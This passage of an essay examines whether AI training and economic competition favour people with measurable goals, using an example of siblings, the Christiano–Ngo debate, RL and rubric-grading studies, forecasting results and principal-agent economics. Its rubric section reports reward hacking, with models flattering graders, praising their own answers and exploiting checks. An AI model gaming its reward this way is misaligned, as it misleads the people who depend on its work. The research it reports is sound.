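The measure also needs a definite goal to rank plans by. It fits the brother now that he has made up his mind, but a year earlier he had no definite goal. So we can use it to describe the worry about goals that are hard to measure, but not the worry about goals that people haven't settled. Nobody could calculate the bits for a real assistant, because the weighting Hubinger prefers is uncomputable. The definition is useful mainly for distinguishing an AI's willingness, its ability at each goal, and the balance between its abilities.

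In the discussion of the 2019 post, someone asked why people couldn't tell an AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has figured out the others. An intent-aligned AI would obey. Pichai could therefore avoid the bad outcome in Hubinger's example, as long as he saw it coming and could hold back despite competition from other companies.

### Why training might cause a gap

A language model first learns to predict text, including novels, memoirs and advice columns as well as company accounts, so it learns a good deal about family life. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely.

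This takes a very large number of rewards. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 maths problems. Each training run had 200 rounds, and in every round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million answers in all. A teacher who spent a minute on each answer would need more than 13 years of full-time work to mark them. A program can mark them all for almost nothing by comparing each final answer with the correct one.

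If we rewarded advice to people like the brother by how close they are to their children a year later, each round would need 8,192 results and last a year, so the 200 rounds would take 200 years. The method also compares different answers to the same question, so each family would somehow have to follow 16 different pieces of advice, starting afresh after each.

For open-ended conversation, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting people's choices is expensive, but developers do it once, and the reward model can then score a million answers cheaply. Developers can therefore reward advice cheaply, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the advice worked, because people choose between answers by reading them.

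### Does general ability close the gap?

The gap might not matter if skills that AI learns on measurable tasks carry over to everything else. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against Christiano's slow scenario partly for this reason. To push a measurable target to a harmful extreme while people resisted, an AI would need to understand many things that are hard to measure, such as how those people would respond. Ngo thought that an AI with such general understanding would also be easier to train to pursue vague targets. People use general understanding to follow vague instructions too, so a new waiter told to "make the regulars feel at home" needs only an example or two.

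Ngo later stopped fully endorsing this part of the argument, because he had assumed Christiano was writing about narrow systems with little understanding of the world, and Christiano said he wasn't. But in the discussion that followed, they came closer to identifying their real disagreement.

Ngo expected developers to train AI mostly on tasks with quick feedback, because real tasks that take years are too slow to learn from by trial and error. The AI would learn to reason well and follow a wide range of instructions, then apply both skills to longer tasks. Ngo saw no reason for an AI trained this way to be biased toward goals that are easy to measure. Following "help me get closer to my daughter" would draw on the same general skill as following "raise revenue".

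Christiano agreed that AI might well learn to handle longer tasks. He reasoned that if training can cover tasks lasting from one second to one month, it already spans about six powers of ten, and reaching two years takes only about one more. Developers could also realistically collect 10,000 past examples of plans that took a year. But he thought it completely unclear whether an AI that could generalise to longer tasks could also generalise from things people can measure to things they can't. Evaluations after a year are much like evaluations after a week, whereas what people really want is a different kind of thing that they can't define cleanly.

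If Christiano's argument is right, an assistant that has learned to plan next quarter's bakery sales may also manage the sister's ten-year expansion plan, because both can be judged by the bakery's accounts. The brother's goal differs from next quarter's sales in more than its time span, so progress on long tasks might help his sister much more than him.

Much of the exchange was about motives. Christiano worried that an AI trained to follow instructions might instead learn to do whatever the instructor would rate highly. Ngo thought it more natural for the AI to learn to care about what the instructor meant, because the instructions are what it sees during training. Both camps in the siblings' case assume the assistant has good motives, but a similar doubt applies to its skill. An assistant could sincerely want the brother to be close to his children and still have learned much more in training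 about which advice sounds good than about which advice works.

Neither of them thought the question settled. Christiano said that how well AI generalises was an open empirical question, and he thought that techniques for getting AI to do what people want, even where they can't easily measure it, would most likely succeed. Researchers have since run relevant experiments, though with models much less general than the ones Ngo had in mind.

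### From maths to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies got maths problems, some got questions with reference answers from many subjects, and some got open-ended conversational requests. The reward came either from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without access to the correct answer.

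They tested every copy on maths, coding and conversation. The conversation scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often another AI prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths | Automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
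| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Automatic check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Ngo's side can point out that training on maths problems, with reward only for right answers, raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%. But training on conversation raised it much more. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3%. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap in a model twice the size, and a second AI judge ranked the models in the same order.

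Training on conversation improved maths and coding almost as much as training on maths did, which is better news for the brother. A developer who wants a good all-round assistant so has a reason to train it on open-ended requests, even if most customers are like his sister. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the maths problems with conversation and scored everything with the reward model, the maths score barely moved and the conversation score rose from 34.3% to 54.0%.

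Conversation did need more training than maths. With 1,000 conversation prompts, the model had made most of its gain in maths, but its conversation score was only 34.8%. That score rose to 46.4% with 3,000 prompts and 61.2% with 5,000. The model also trained for more rounds on the larger sets, so the extra practice may have mattered as much as the variety of prompts. Either way, a developer with a small budget would at first see most of the benefit in maths.

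These conversation scores measure how well the model wrote answers that an AI judge preferred, after training on a reward that also predicted preferences. A preference takes seconds to measure, so conversation was also a measurable task in this experiment, though the measure was less exact. The model got much better at giving people answers they would choose, but the trials of flattering chatbots show that such answers can be far from good advice.

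### Skills that carry over and skills that fade

Training on maths can also make a model worse at other things. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained for maths and found that only some improved in other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried their skills over much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks outside maths.

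Cheng and colleagues found that even reinforcement learning isn't reliable in this respect. They trained two models on the same problems, and both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved where the other declined. To find out why, they compared how one of the models, Qwen3-14B, approached 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. It had mostly learned to favour some strategies over others, though about 13% of its answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in its 16 answers to the same question before training.

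Cheng and colleagues then built a simplified mathematical model of this process. Suppose $\pi_0(z)$ is how often the model used strategy $z$ on a new task before training, $S$ is the set of strategies that the training problems most strongly support for that task, and $M$ is the set of strategies that would actually work on it. They proved that, in the limit of long training with almost nothing holding the model to its old habits, the chance that it picks a working strategy becomes:

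$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

The model keeps only the strategies in $S$ and uses them in the same proportions as before. Suppose that a model asked about the writing residency spends half of its attempts comparing the options by some number, 30% imagining an ordinary week under each option, and 20% considering what the person would regret. If only the last two strategies help the brother, the model starts with a 50% chance of using a helpful one. That chance falls to zero if maths problems strengthen only the comparison of numbers, and rises to 100% if they instead strengthen only the strategy of imagining each option in detail.

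The percentages are invented, and the formula leaves out how well the model carries out a strategy. But it shows how an assistant could become less able to help him while staying just as willing, because its training never rewarded the approach he needed. It also explains why there is no general answer to whether maths training helps with everything else. The other tasks that Cheng and colleagues tested, such as coding and planning, were also ones that researchers could score, so the experiments don't show whether skill at advising people would improve or worsen.

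### Scoring answers with a checklist

A reward model predicts a preference without giving reasons, which is a crude way to score an answer about medicine. Many developers therefore use rubrics. Somebody writes a list of criteria for each question, and a second AI, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each of them. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the grader thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

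$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for advice about the residency might give 3 points for discussing the effect on the children, 2 for discussing what the brother could write in three months, and 1 for mentioning the deadline. An answer that covered only the first two would score 5 out of 6. Rubrics seem to let developers train assistants cheaply on hard-to-measure goals, because experts can put some of their judgement into the criteria once and an AI can apply those criteria millions of times.

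In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for medical and scientific questions. They trained one model with a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a more accurate but more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the graders' decisions.

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising long after the answers had stopped improving. Three models checked the criteria that the grader had newly started to credit at each stage of training. By the end, all three rejected 65% of these credits in medicine, up from 39% near the start, and 75% in science, up from 63%. The grader accepted answers that did only one of two required things, or credited answers for claims they didn't make. The better grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often,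 and its error rate didn't rise.

This limits what even a well-meaning assistant can do, so it isn't only a problem with the AI that games a metric, which both camps have set aside. While a model is learning to satisfy a careless grader, it isn't learning medicine, and trying to help a patient later won't make up for what it didn't learn.

Even with the more accurate grader, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In the residency example, a long answer that touched on every point would get 6 out of 6. A friend's answer that said only "your daughter starts school that month, so ask them about the spring" might get 4 but be far more useful.

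Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the three checking models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising when an answer meets a criterion and when it doesn't. Human graders agree with one another about as well. So a good AI can now apply an expert's criteria nearly as reliably as another expert can. It is harder to write criteria that leave out nothing important, and skill at applying them doesn't help with that. The judges who preferred the original model were also AI, so the experiment can't show which answers doctors would have chosen or which would have been better for patients.

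Automatic checks have faults too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models mostly exploit the letter of the rules on tasks with automatic checks. Under rubrics, they learn to flatter, praise their own answers and write too much, which is harder to detect. A developer can often fix a faulty check by adding a test that the cheating program fails. It is less clear what to add to a rubric to keep a confident tone from swaying the grader.

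Researchers are improving rubrics quickly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't settle on a template that satisfies the whole list. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a grader that writes criteria to fit the two answers it is comparing. It averaged 89.4 on four tests of agreement with human preferences, 5.1 points more than the best open reward model that gives only a single score. *Open Rubric System* calls for larger studies to establish whether rubrics can produce the kind of large gains in ability that automatic checks did in maths. These improvements should help the brother, but *Open Rubric System* is again judged against human preferences, and a preference for an answer is still only a proxy for its effect on his life.

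### When the answer comes late but is clear

The brother's goal is hard to measure partly because the results arrive late and partly because they are unclear even then. Forecasting can involve the first problem without the second. Someone who predicts April's average petrol price can't check the answer in advance, but can check it in May.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

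Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithms of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that then happened, losing to them by 20.03 points on that yes-or-no question is like having given it 49%, and losing by 0.26 points is like having given it 59.8%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But as a team, the bots went from far behind to level in about a year, on questions about politics, business and science that call for a good deal of judgement.

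This counts against the idea that AI will stay weak wherever feedback is slow. It fits Christiano's expectation that skills could carry over to longer tasks, and suggests why they might. A developer doesn't have to wait for April's petrol price, because thousands of past questions already have answers. As long as those answers are clear, a developer can mostly make up for slow feedback by collecting enough past questions.

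Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI models with people who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone, although they do better when they can discuss questions and update their answers.

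Good Judgment also suspects that some AI forecasters mostly repeat other people's judgement. One model's predictions had a 0.994 correlation with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, an AI that relied on market prices only matched the market, while superforecasters beat it. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast interest rates. But there is no market in whether a particular man should spend three months abroad, so an assistant that relied on other people's estimates would have less to base its advice on.

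Good Judgment points out that Metaculus questions are all short-term, too. In the spring season they resolved within about five months. Nobody has compared bots and professionals in this way on questions that take twenty years to resolve, and there are fewer past examples of such questions.

Still, better forecasting would help the brother directly. His assistant could estimate how likely he is to finish a draft at the residency, how often he would call home, and whether his employer would take him back. Each of these questions would have a clear answer within a year, and an assistant that had learned from thousands of similar ones might well predict the answers better than he could. He could then choose with a much more accurate idea of what each option would bring.

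Choosing well is harder to learn from feedback than predicting well. We find out the price of petrol whatever we forecast, but if he goes to the residency, he will never find out how the three months at home would have gone. Even if he could compare the two, he would have to decide how many missed bedtimes a finished draft was worth. An assistant can learn a good deal from him about how he weighs them, as it did during his year of questions, but it can't practise on thousands of past cases where the right choice is known.

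## Why might principals with crisp targets gain ground anyway?

The sister's assistant may be better at its job than her brother's. Even if AI developers closed that gap, she might have other advantages that add up over the years. In the 2021 discussion with Ngo, Christiano argued that measurable goals would spread because the people who hold them do well.

Ngo had asked where any overall drift toward measurable goals would come from. Politicians weren't pushing for it, and he wished they would try harder to raise GDP or cut carbon emissions. He also expected that millions of organisations chasing different simple targets would mostly cancel one another out. Christiano answered, in effect, that nobody has to choose the drift:

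1. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue.
2. The people, firms and governments that pursue them are therefore more successful.
3. Success brings resources, so they come to control a growing share of the total.

If this is right, it doesn't help much when principals with crisp targets cancel out each other's efforts. Two bakery chains competing for the same customers may cancel out each other's advertising, but whichever wins, the shops end up with an owner who wants revenue.

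Christiano thought AI would widen the difference in step 1, and that the competition we already have would be enough to bring about the later steps. He also expected principals to concentrate on the measurable parts of their own goals. A hospital that wants to cure its patients and to comfort them might get much better at cutting waiting times and no better at comfort, even without losing anything to a rival. He accepted that everyone might benefit enormously along the way, because his concern was who has how much influence over the very long term.

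Step 3 holds only for measurable goals that bring in resources, such as revenue, or whose measured success persuades other people to provide them. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under three hours has a crisp target, but reaching it gives her nothing to invest. Principals with vague goals can also gain resources, as when a monastery owns land whose rent rises every year.

Christiano was also describing a world in which people had failed to align AI, so some of the advantages behind steps 1 and 2 may disappear when every assistant tries to do what its principal wants.

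### Holding an organisation together

Christiano thought the advantage of measurable goals came mainly from internal coherence and stability. Suppose the sister's chain has grown to 40 shops. Managers who have never met can all ask whether a change would raise revenue, so their decisions tend to fit together. If she sells the company, the next owner can keep the same target.

A foundation might instead have the goal of helping a town flourish. One officer pays for plans for a bypass to make the high street quieter, while another pays for a riverside park on land the bypass would cross. Both have a reasonable idea of flourishing. Then a new director with a third idea drops both projects.

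The economist Michael Jensen made a similar case about companies in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued that nobody can maximise two things at once, so purposeful behaviour requires a single objective. He thought a "balanced scorecard", which tracks several measures side by side, could help managers understand what makes their company valuable. But he objected to judging or paying managers by it, because it gives no single score to separate good performance from bad.

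This supports Christiano's mechanism, though less than it seems to. To act coherently, a principal needs a settled way to make trade-offs, not an easy way to measure results. If the brother decides that bedtimes come before the novel whenever the two clash, he can act as consistently as his sister, even though nobody could measure how well he is living. He lacked coherence during the year he spent deciding, but he regains most of it afterwards.

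Willing assistants should also help. Forty human officers will interpret "help the town flourish" differently, partly because each has a career to think about. Copies of one assistant can share the same notes on what the founders meant, and would probably notice that the park and the bypass conflict before anyone had spent money.

AI assistants can't help as much when the people in charge disagree. Suppose three councillors are choosing among three projects for their legacy, and whichever one they choose, a majority of them prefers another. If each new vote favours a different project, an assistant that does what the council wants will start all three and finish none. If the council had instead agreed to minimise the cost of flood damage, the assistant would at least have finished a flood wall.

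### Work that nobody can reward

Organisations also favour measurable goals because of how they pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the tested material and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover.

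Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model that shows when the opponents are right. In one version, a homeowner hires a contractor who divides his effort between two tasks. He puts $t_1$ into things she can't measure, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, and $t_2$ into finishing on time. She pays him

$$\text{pay} = \alpha x + \beta$$

where $x$ is his measured result on timeliness, $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus and $\beta$ is a fixed wage. Two assumptions do most of the work. He gets tired in the same way whichever task he is doing, so an hour on one makes him less willing to spend an hour on the other. And the job is worthless to her if he puts nothing into the unmeasured task, as it would be if he finished her kitchen on time with the pipes in the wrong place.

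Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractor will work 40 hours a week without a bonus, and that the job's value is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. With a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows her wishes. She asks for 20 hours of each, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If she adds a bonus for finishing early, he may work 50 hours, but he spends them all on speed, and the value is 0 × 50 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in this situation the best bonus is zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind an uncertain income.

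More generally, they found that an employer should offer a smaller bonus for one task if she can't measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. A fixed wage protects the unmeasured work, but then nobody works more hours than they would give willingly. An employer whose goals are all easy to measure can get more out of her staff by paying for results. Principals whose goals are hard to measure are therefore at a disadvantage when they employ human workers.

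Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker and employer who share the same objective can reach the best possible outcome without incentive pay. An intent-aligned assistant comes close to this, because it attends to both a homeowner's pipes and her deadline simply because she cares about them.

In this respect, good AI should help the brother more than it helps his sister. She could always pay her managers a bonus for higher sales, but he could never have paid someone according to how well he flourished, because they would have disagreed about how much he owed. With willing assistants, neither of them needs a bonus scheme, and he gets hard work on a goal that he previously had no way to reward people for pursuing.

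### Finding out whether the work was any good

Good motives don't guarantee good work, so the siblings still have reason to check what their assistants do. The sister can do this easily by looking at her accounts. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes work cheap, checking it will become the main limit on what an economy can achieve.

They compare two costs for each task $i$. The cost to automate it is

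$$c_A(i) = \frac{H_i}{K\,(A+P)}$$

where $H_i$ is how complicated the task is, $K$ is the amount of computing power, and $A$ and $P$ are the stocks of public and private knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost to verify it is

$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_i}{S}$$

where $w$ is what an expert charges, $t_i$ is how long it takes before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and $S$ is the expert's experience. Firms use AI for a task if $c_A$ is lower than a human wage. They have somebody verify it if $c_H$ is lower than the most they are willing to spend on checking.

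If computing power doubles, every task costs half as much to do but the same amount to check. Suppose the sister can tell within a week whether a new price works, while her brother needs ten years to find out whether advice about his children was good. If the same expert does the checking, checking his task costs about 520 times as much as checking hers.

That multiplier is probably too harsh in his case. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost because whoever vouches for the work remains responsible until the result is known. A firm that guaranteed its advice would have to charge for that responsibility. But the brother isn't asking anyone to guarantee how his life turns out, and an old friend who checks on him twice a year for ten years does much less than ten years of work.

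Better experts don't necessarily make checking cheaper, either. Catalini and colleagues consider what happens if experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If someone with four times the experience checks work four times as quickly but charges eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much. That could make good advice about unusual problems too expensive for most people.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to verify. This gap can understate the share of tasks that AI does unchecked. For example, of ten equally important tasks, AI might be able to do six cheaply and people might be able to afford to verify five, with four tasks in both groups. The gap is then only 10 percentage points, but AI will do two of the ten tasks, or 20%, without anyone checking. Catalini and colleagues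 point out that the unchecked tasks create the danger, and use the gap as a rough gauge of how many there are.

### What changes if agents don't drift

The most alarming conclusions in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* require AI agents that drift away from what people intended. Catalini and colleagues write $\tau$ for how well aligned the agents are, from 0 to 1, $s_v$ for the share of their work that people can verify, and $L_a$ for the total amount of work they do. The amount of work that uses up resources and only looks useful is then

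$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)\,L_a$$

If AI does 1,000 units of work, 40% of it is verified, and alignment is 0.9, then 60 units are both unverified and misaligned. If alignment is perfect, there are no such units, however little anyone checks. Catalini and colleagues expect alignment to decay as the measurability gap widens, until measured output is enormous but people get little of what they want. An economy of intent-aligned assistants wouldn't reach that point, at least not through unverified, misaligned work.

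Other conclusions would hold without drift. AI would still get cheaper faster than checking does, so people would verify a smaller share of its work. Firms would still stop giving junior staff the routine work that used to turn them into experts. In a simplified version of the model, if people get half as much practice, their experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much, unless they practise in simulations instead. Experts who correct an AI's work would still produce the data that lets the next AI replace them.

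Even so, the model overstates how much this would hurt the brother. Catalini and colleagues count AI work as productive only if people can verify it, so in their model, unverified work by a perfectly aligned AI does no harm but also no good. But if a sincere and competent assistant plans a weekend that the brother's children love, he benefits whether or not an expert approved the plan, and he loses only when the advice turns out to be bad.

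The brother may well miss the bad advice, though. In the model, firms with better-aligned agents have less reason to spend money on verification, which makes sense if misalignment is the only thing that can go wrong. But a well-meaning assistant can still be wrong, and the more the brother trusts its motives, the less he may think to question its judgement.

He could ask a second AI to check the first. Suppose 10% of the advice he gets contains a serious mistake. If an independent checker misses one mistake in ten, 1% of all the advice would contain a serious mistake that goes uncaught. A checker trained on the same data might share the first AI's blind spots and miss eight in ten, which would raise that figure to 8%. Catalini and colleagues use shared blind spots to explain why alignment could decay unnoticed, but honest mistakes can go unnoticed for the same reason. The sister needs a second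 AI less, because her customers' spending is a check that doesn't depend on her assistant's assumptions.

One prediction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* seems to favour the brother. If AI can do all measurable work cheaply, competition should push the price of that work down toward the cost of the computing power it uses. Every bakery would have an equally good pricing assistant, so none would earn more by having one. Catalini and colleagues expect the money to go instead to work that is hard to measure or verify, and to things people value because a human made them.

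Cheap automation threatens people whose work is easy to measure. But the selection argument is about people whose goals are easy to measure, and they can pursue those goals through work that isn't. If customers start paying extra for bread shaped by hand, the sister will hire bakers and advertise the fact. She can still judge the results by her revenue.

### Convincing other people

Many principals depend on people who can't see their work firsthand. Suppose one charity gives glasses to schoolchildren and another helps teenagers grow up to be wise. Both have excellent assistants that write honest reports. The first charity's assistant reports that 4,100 children received glasses and that most of them now read better. The second's reports that the staff think many of the teenagers are becoming more thoughtful, but that it is too early to be sure. A donor who cares more about wisdom than eyesight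 might still give to the first charity, because she can tell that her money did something.

The second charity's director may respond by counting how many teenagers attend its workshops. Her assistant will help, since she wants the charity to survive. In the discussion with Ngo, Christiano noted that non-profits often guide their decisions by a bottom-line number, and seem better at goals that such a number can measure, including recruiting donors.

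The problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described can also arise between the person an assistant works for and the people that person answers to. A chief executive whose bonus depends on quarterly profit is in the same position as the contractor, and her shareholders are in the homeowner's. If she wants the bonus, an assistant that tries to do what she wants will help her neglect whatever the shareholders value but can't measure. Even if every assistant in the company were perfectly aligned with the person it works for, the company would still favour the crisp target.

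The remedies for human workers would still be available. Shareholders could pay her a fixed salary or split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should group the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and put the rest into another. A company might pay its head of sales by results and pay a fixed salary to a colleague who runs research that won't pay off for 15 years.

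Willing assistants could also make numbers less necessary. The donor's own assistant could read the second charity's notes, ask its staff hard questions and give her a view she trusts, work that would have taken her weeks. This would help much less in politics. If a minister says her policies have made the country wiser, her opponents' assistants will sincerely help them argue otherwise. Voters who don't trust either side can agree on the unemployment rate more easily than on wisdom, so a goal whose results nobody can dispute will still be an advantage.

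### Does competition reward the metric or the reality?

Ngo thought Christiano's argument held only where an organisation's success depends on people who watch metrics. Where success depends on reality, chasing a metric can make an organisation lose. For example, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises *sustainable* revenue growth. A company that does everything it can to keep its customers this month may lose them over the following years. A company that trains its employees to hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose employees think usefully.

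He was more worried about organisations whose success depends on pleasing politicians who look only at numbers. But he thought politicians themselves were under little pressure to improve the numbers, since they ignored most of economists' advice on raising GDP.

Christiano answered that making money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are also easy to measure. Firms benefit because these long-term goals blend into shorter-term ones they can also measure.

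They were partly using "measurable" in different ways. Whether a company survives for 20 years is easy to check and hard to dispute, but the answer comes so late that, on a strict definition, survival is a poor example of a crisp target. Still, Christiano's reply explains why the delay is less of a problem for the sister than for her brother. Each year's accounts give her a hint in the same terms as her final goal, while he has only things like a good weekend or a slammed door, from which he can predict almost nothing about how close he will be to his daughter when she is 30.

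So Ngo's objection works well against crude targets and less well against profit itself. But even a firm that maximises profit may not survive. *Profit Maximization and The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Radner and Dutta, 1997) examines the old idea that competition eventually leaves only firms that maximise profit. In its model, an owner who maximises the expected value of the dividends she takes out is certain to go bust eventually. Firms run in many other ways make money, attract investors and have some chance of surviving for ever. If new firms vary enough in how they behave, almost none of the long-run survivors will have been maximising profit.

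For example, suppose an owner keeps enough cash to survive three bad years and pays herself everything above that. If bad years come at random, she will eventually have four in a row and run out. An owner who lets the reserve keep growing may never run out. She takes out less money than a profit-maximiser would, but her firm is more likely to still exist in a century.

Other economists' models favour profit-maximisers, so this doesn't refute Christiano, but it means competition needn't select for the target that people find most natural to measure. For example, the owners of a family firm might want to "look after the town" and keep large reserves because they can't say exactly what the town will need. Their firm could outlast a rival that pays out every spare pound.

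Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how strong competition is. Ngo pointed out that the largest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, and that governments already regulated finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms than the ones Christiano described. He thought innovation, which is hard to measure, drove the economy more than polishing metrics did. If AI made everyone much richer, he expected people to tolerate a lot of inefficiency. But he expected races to the bottom in some areas, such as addictive news feeds.

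Rivalry between countries might leave less room for this. Ngo thought a military lead would probably depend on a few crucial technologies, so a country could compete without reshaping its whole society. In 2021, the United States didn't seem to him very worried about falling behind China, while Christiano thought this was one of its policymakers' main concerns. Christiano disagreed with Ngo fairly strongly about competition in general, but didn't consider the disagreement central, because his argument requires only that measurable goals become *relatively* easier to pursue.

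That is true of the direction of the drift, but its speed still depends on competition. A company with huge reserves can survive being a little less efficient for decades. We need evidence to know how much of that slack real organisations have and what they do with it.

### How small advantages add up

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the argument over speed. All the growth rates in it are invented. Suppose that principals with crisp targets and principals with vague goals each start with half of the world's resources, and that the crisp side's wealth grows by 10% a year and the vague side's by 8%. After $t$ years, the crisp side's share is

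$$s(t) = \frac{1.10^t}{1.10^t + 1.08^t}$$

This comes to 63% after 30 years and 86% after 100. Nobody has to become poorer for this to happen. After 30 years the vague side is ten times as rich as at the start, and its members may feel that things are going very well.

If the difference in growth disappears after ten years, the crisp side's share levels off at about 55%. The difference could disappear if checking became easy, or if AI became as good at hard-to-measure work as at everything else. A smaller difference that lasts eventually has a larger effect. If the crisp side grew 10% a year and the other side 9.5%, the crisp side would have 61% after a century.

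The same calculation shows how much the brother's need for time to decide what he wants matters. If his wealth stands still for one year while he thinks and then grows as fast as his sister's, her share of their combined wealth rises to 52% and stays there. If his idea of flourishing keeps changing and he has to spend one year in every ten rethinking it, she has 72% after a century. Both figures assume that his money sits idle while he thinks, which he may be able to avoid.

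Faster growth would shorten the timetable. Christiano considered it quite likely that AI would speed up economic growth enormously. If the crisp side's wealth grew by 100% a year and the vague side's by 80%, the crisp side would have 74% after ten years. At today's growth rates, a gap in ability or in the effort of checking does little damage if researchers close it within a decade. With growth that fast, it would have done most of the damage before they closed it.

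Redistribution can stop the drift without closing the gap. If the two sides grow at 10% and 8%, as before, and a government taxes everyone's wealth at 2% a year and divides the money equally between them, the crisp side's share rises to about 69% and stays there. But the tax has to continue, and the side that pays more than it gets back has a growing share of the resources to oppose it with.

The model doesn't specify why one side grows more slowly. Suppose the siblings' assistants are equally good and both earn a 10% return, but the brother spends 2% of his wealth each year on long holidays with his children, while his sister reinvests everything. He falls behind at about the same rate as in the original example, and measurability has nothing to do with it. If his sister's crisp target were visiting every country in the world, her travel spending might make her fall behind even faster.

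## Do organisations and AI companies show this pressure today?

If Christiano is right, human organisations with specific targets should already be getting more done than those with vague ones, and gaining money, customers or power as a result. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether specific goals help people get more done. There is less evidence on whether getting more done brings in resources, and some companies kept meeting their targets until they went bankrupt.

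### Specific goals against "do your best"

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham have led much of the research on goals. In a typical experiment, one group gets a specific, difficult goal, such as listing twelve uses for a coat hanger in a minute, and another group simply does its best. The people with the specific goal usually perform better. Locke and Latham put the advantage at 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on which studies they pool, which means the average person with a specific goal outperforms about 66% to 79% of the people doing their best.

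Even the best-known critics, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), agree in *Goals Gone Wild* that the basic finding holds across hundreds of experiments on four continents. People with a difficult goal work harder and persist longer because they can see how far they still have to go. If the goal is also specific, their attention is less likely to wander.

The advantage shrinks as tasks get more complicated. In a 1987 analysis of earlier experiments, Wood, Mento and Locke found an advantage of 0.76 standard deviations for easy tasks such as brainstorming, and 0.42 for complex ones such as scientific work or running a simulated business. Ordóñez and colleagues cite experiments on complex tasks in which people with specific goals did worse than people doing their best, and an air traffic control simulation in which the goal interfered with learning the job. Someone chasing a number has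 less reason to try an unfamiliar method that might work better. The brother spent most of his year trying things out, so a strict target at the start might have held him back.

Experimenters also tend to score people only on what the goal named, which hides anything those people neglected. Staw and Boettger avoided this in an experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues describe. Students proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure about their business college, with grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students who were just doing their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students with an explicit goal to fix one or the other. In another experiment, people picking stocks had one goal for quantity and one for quality, and they sacrificed quality when both goals were difficult.

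A precise goal can even reduce the quantity it is meant to increase. Many New York cab drivers aim to earn double the day's rent on the cab and go home once they have it. Suppose a driver's target is $200, and she earns $40 an hour in the rain and $20 an hour when it's dry. She works 5 hours on the wet day and 10 on the dry one, and earns $400. If she had worked 7.5 hours on each day, she would have earned $450 for the same 15 hours. Her mistake is setting a daily target, when a monthly one would be just as easy to measure.

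### Companies that hit the wrong target

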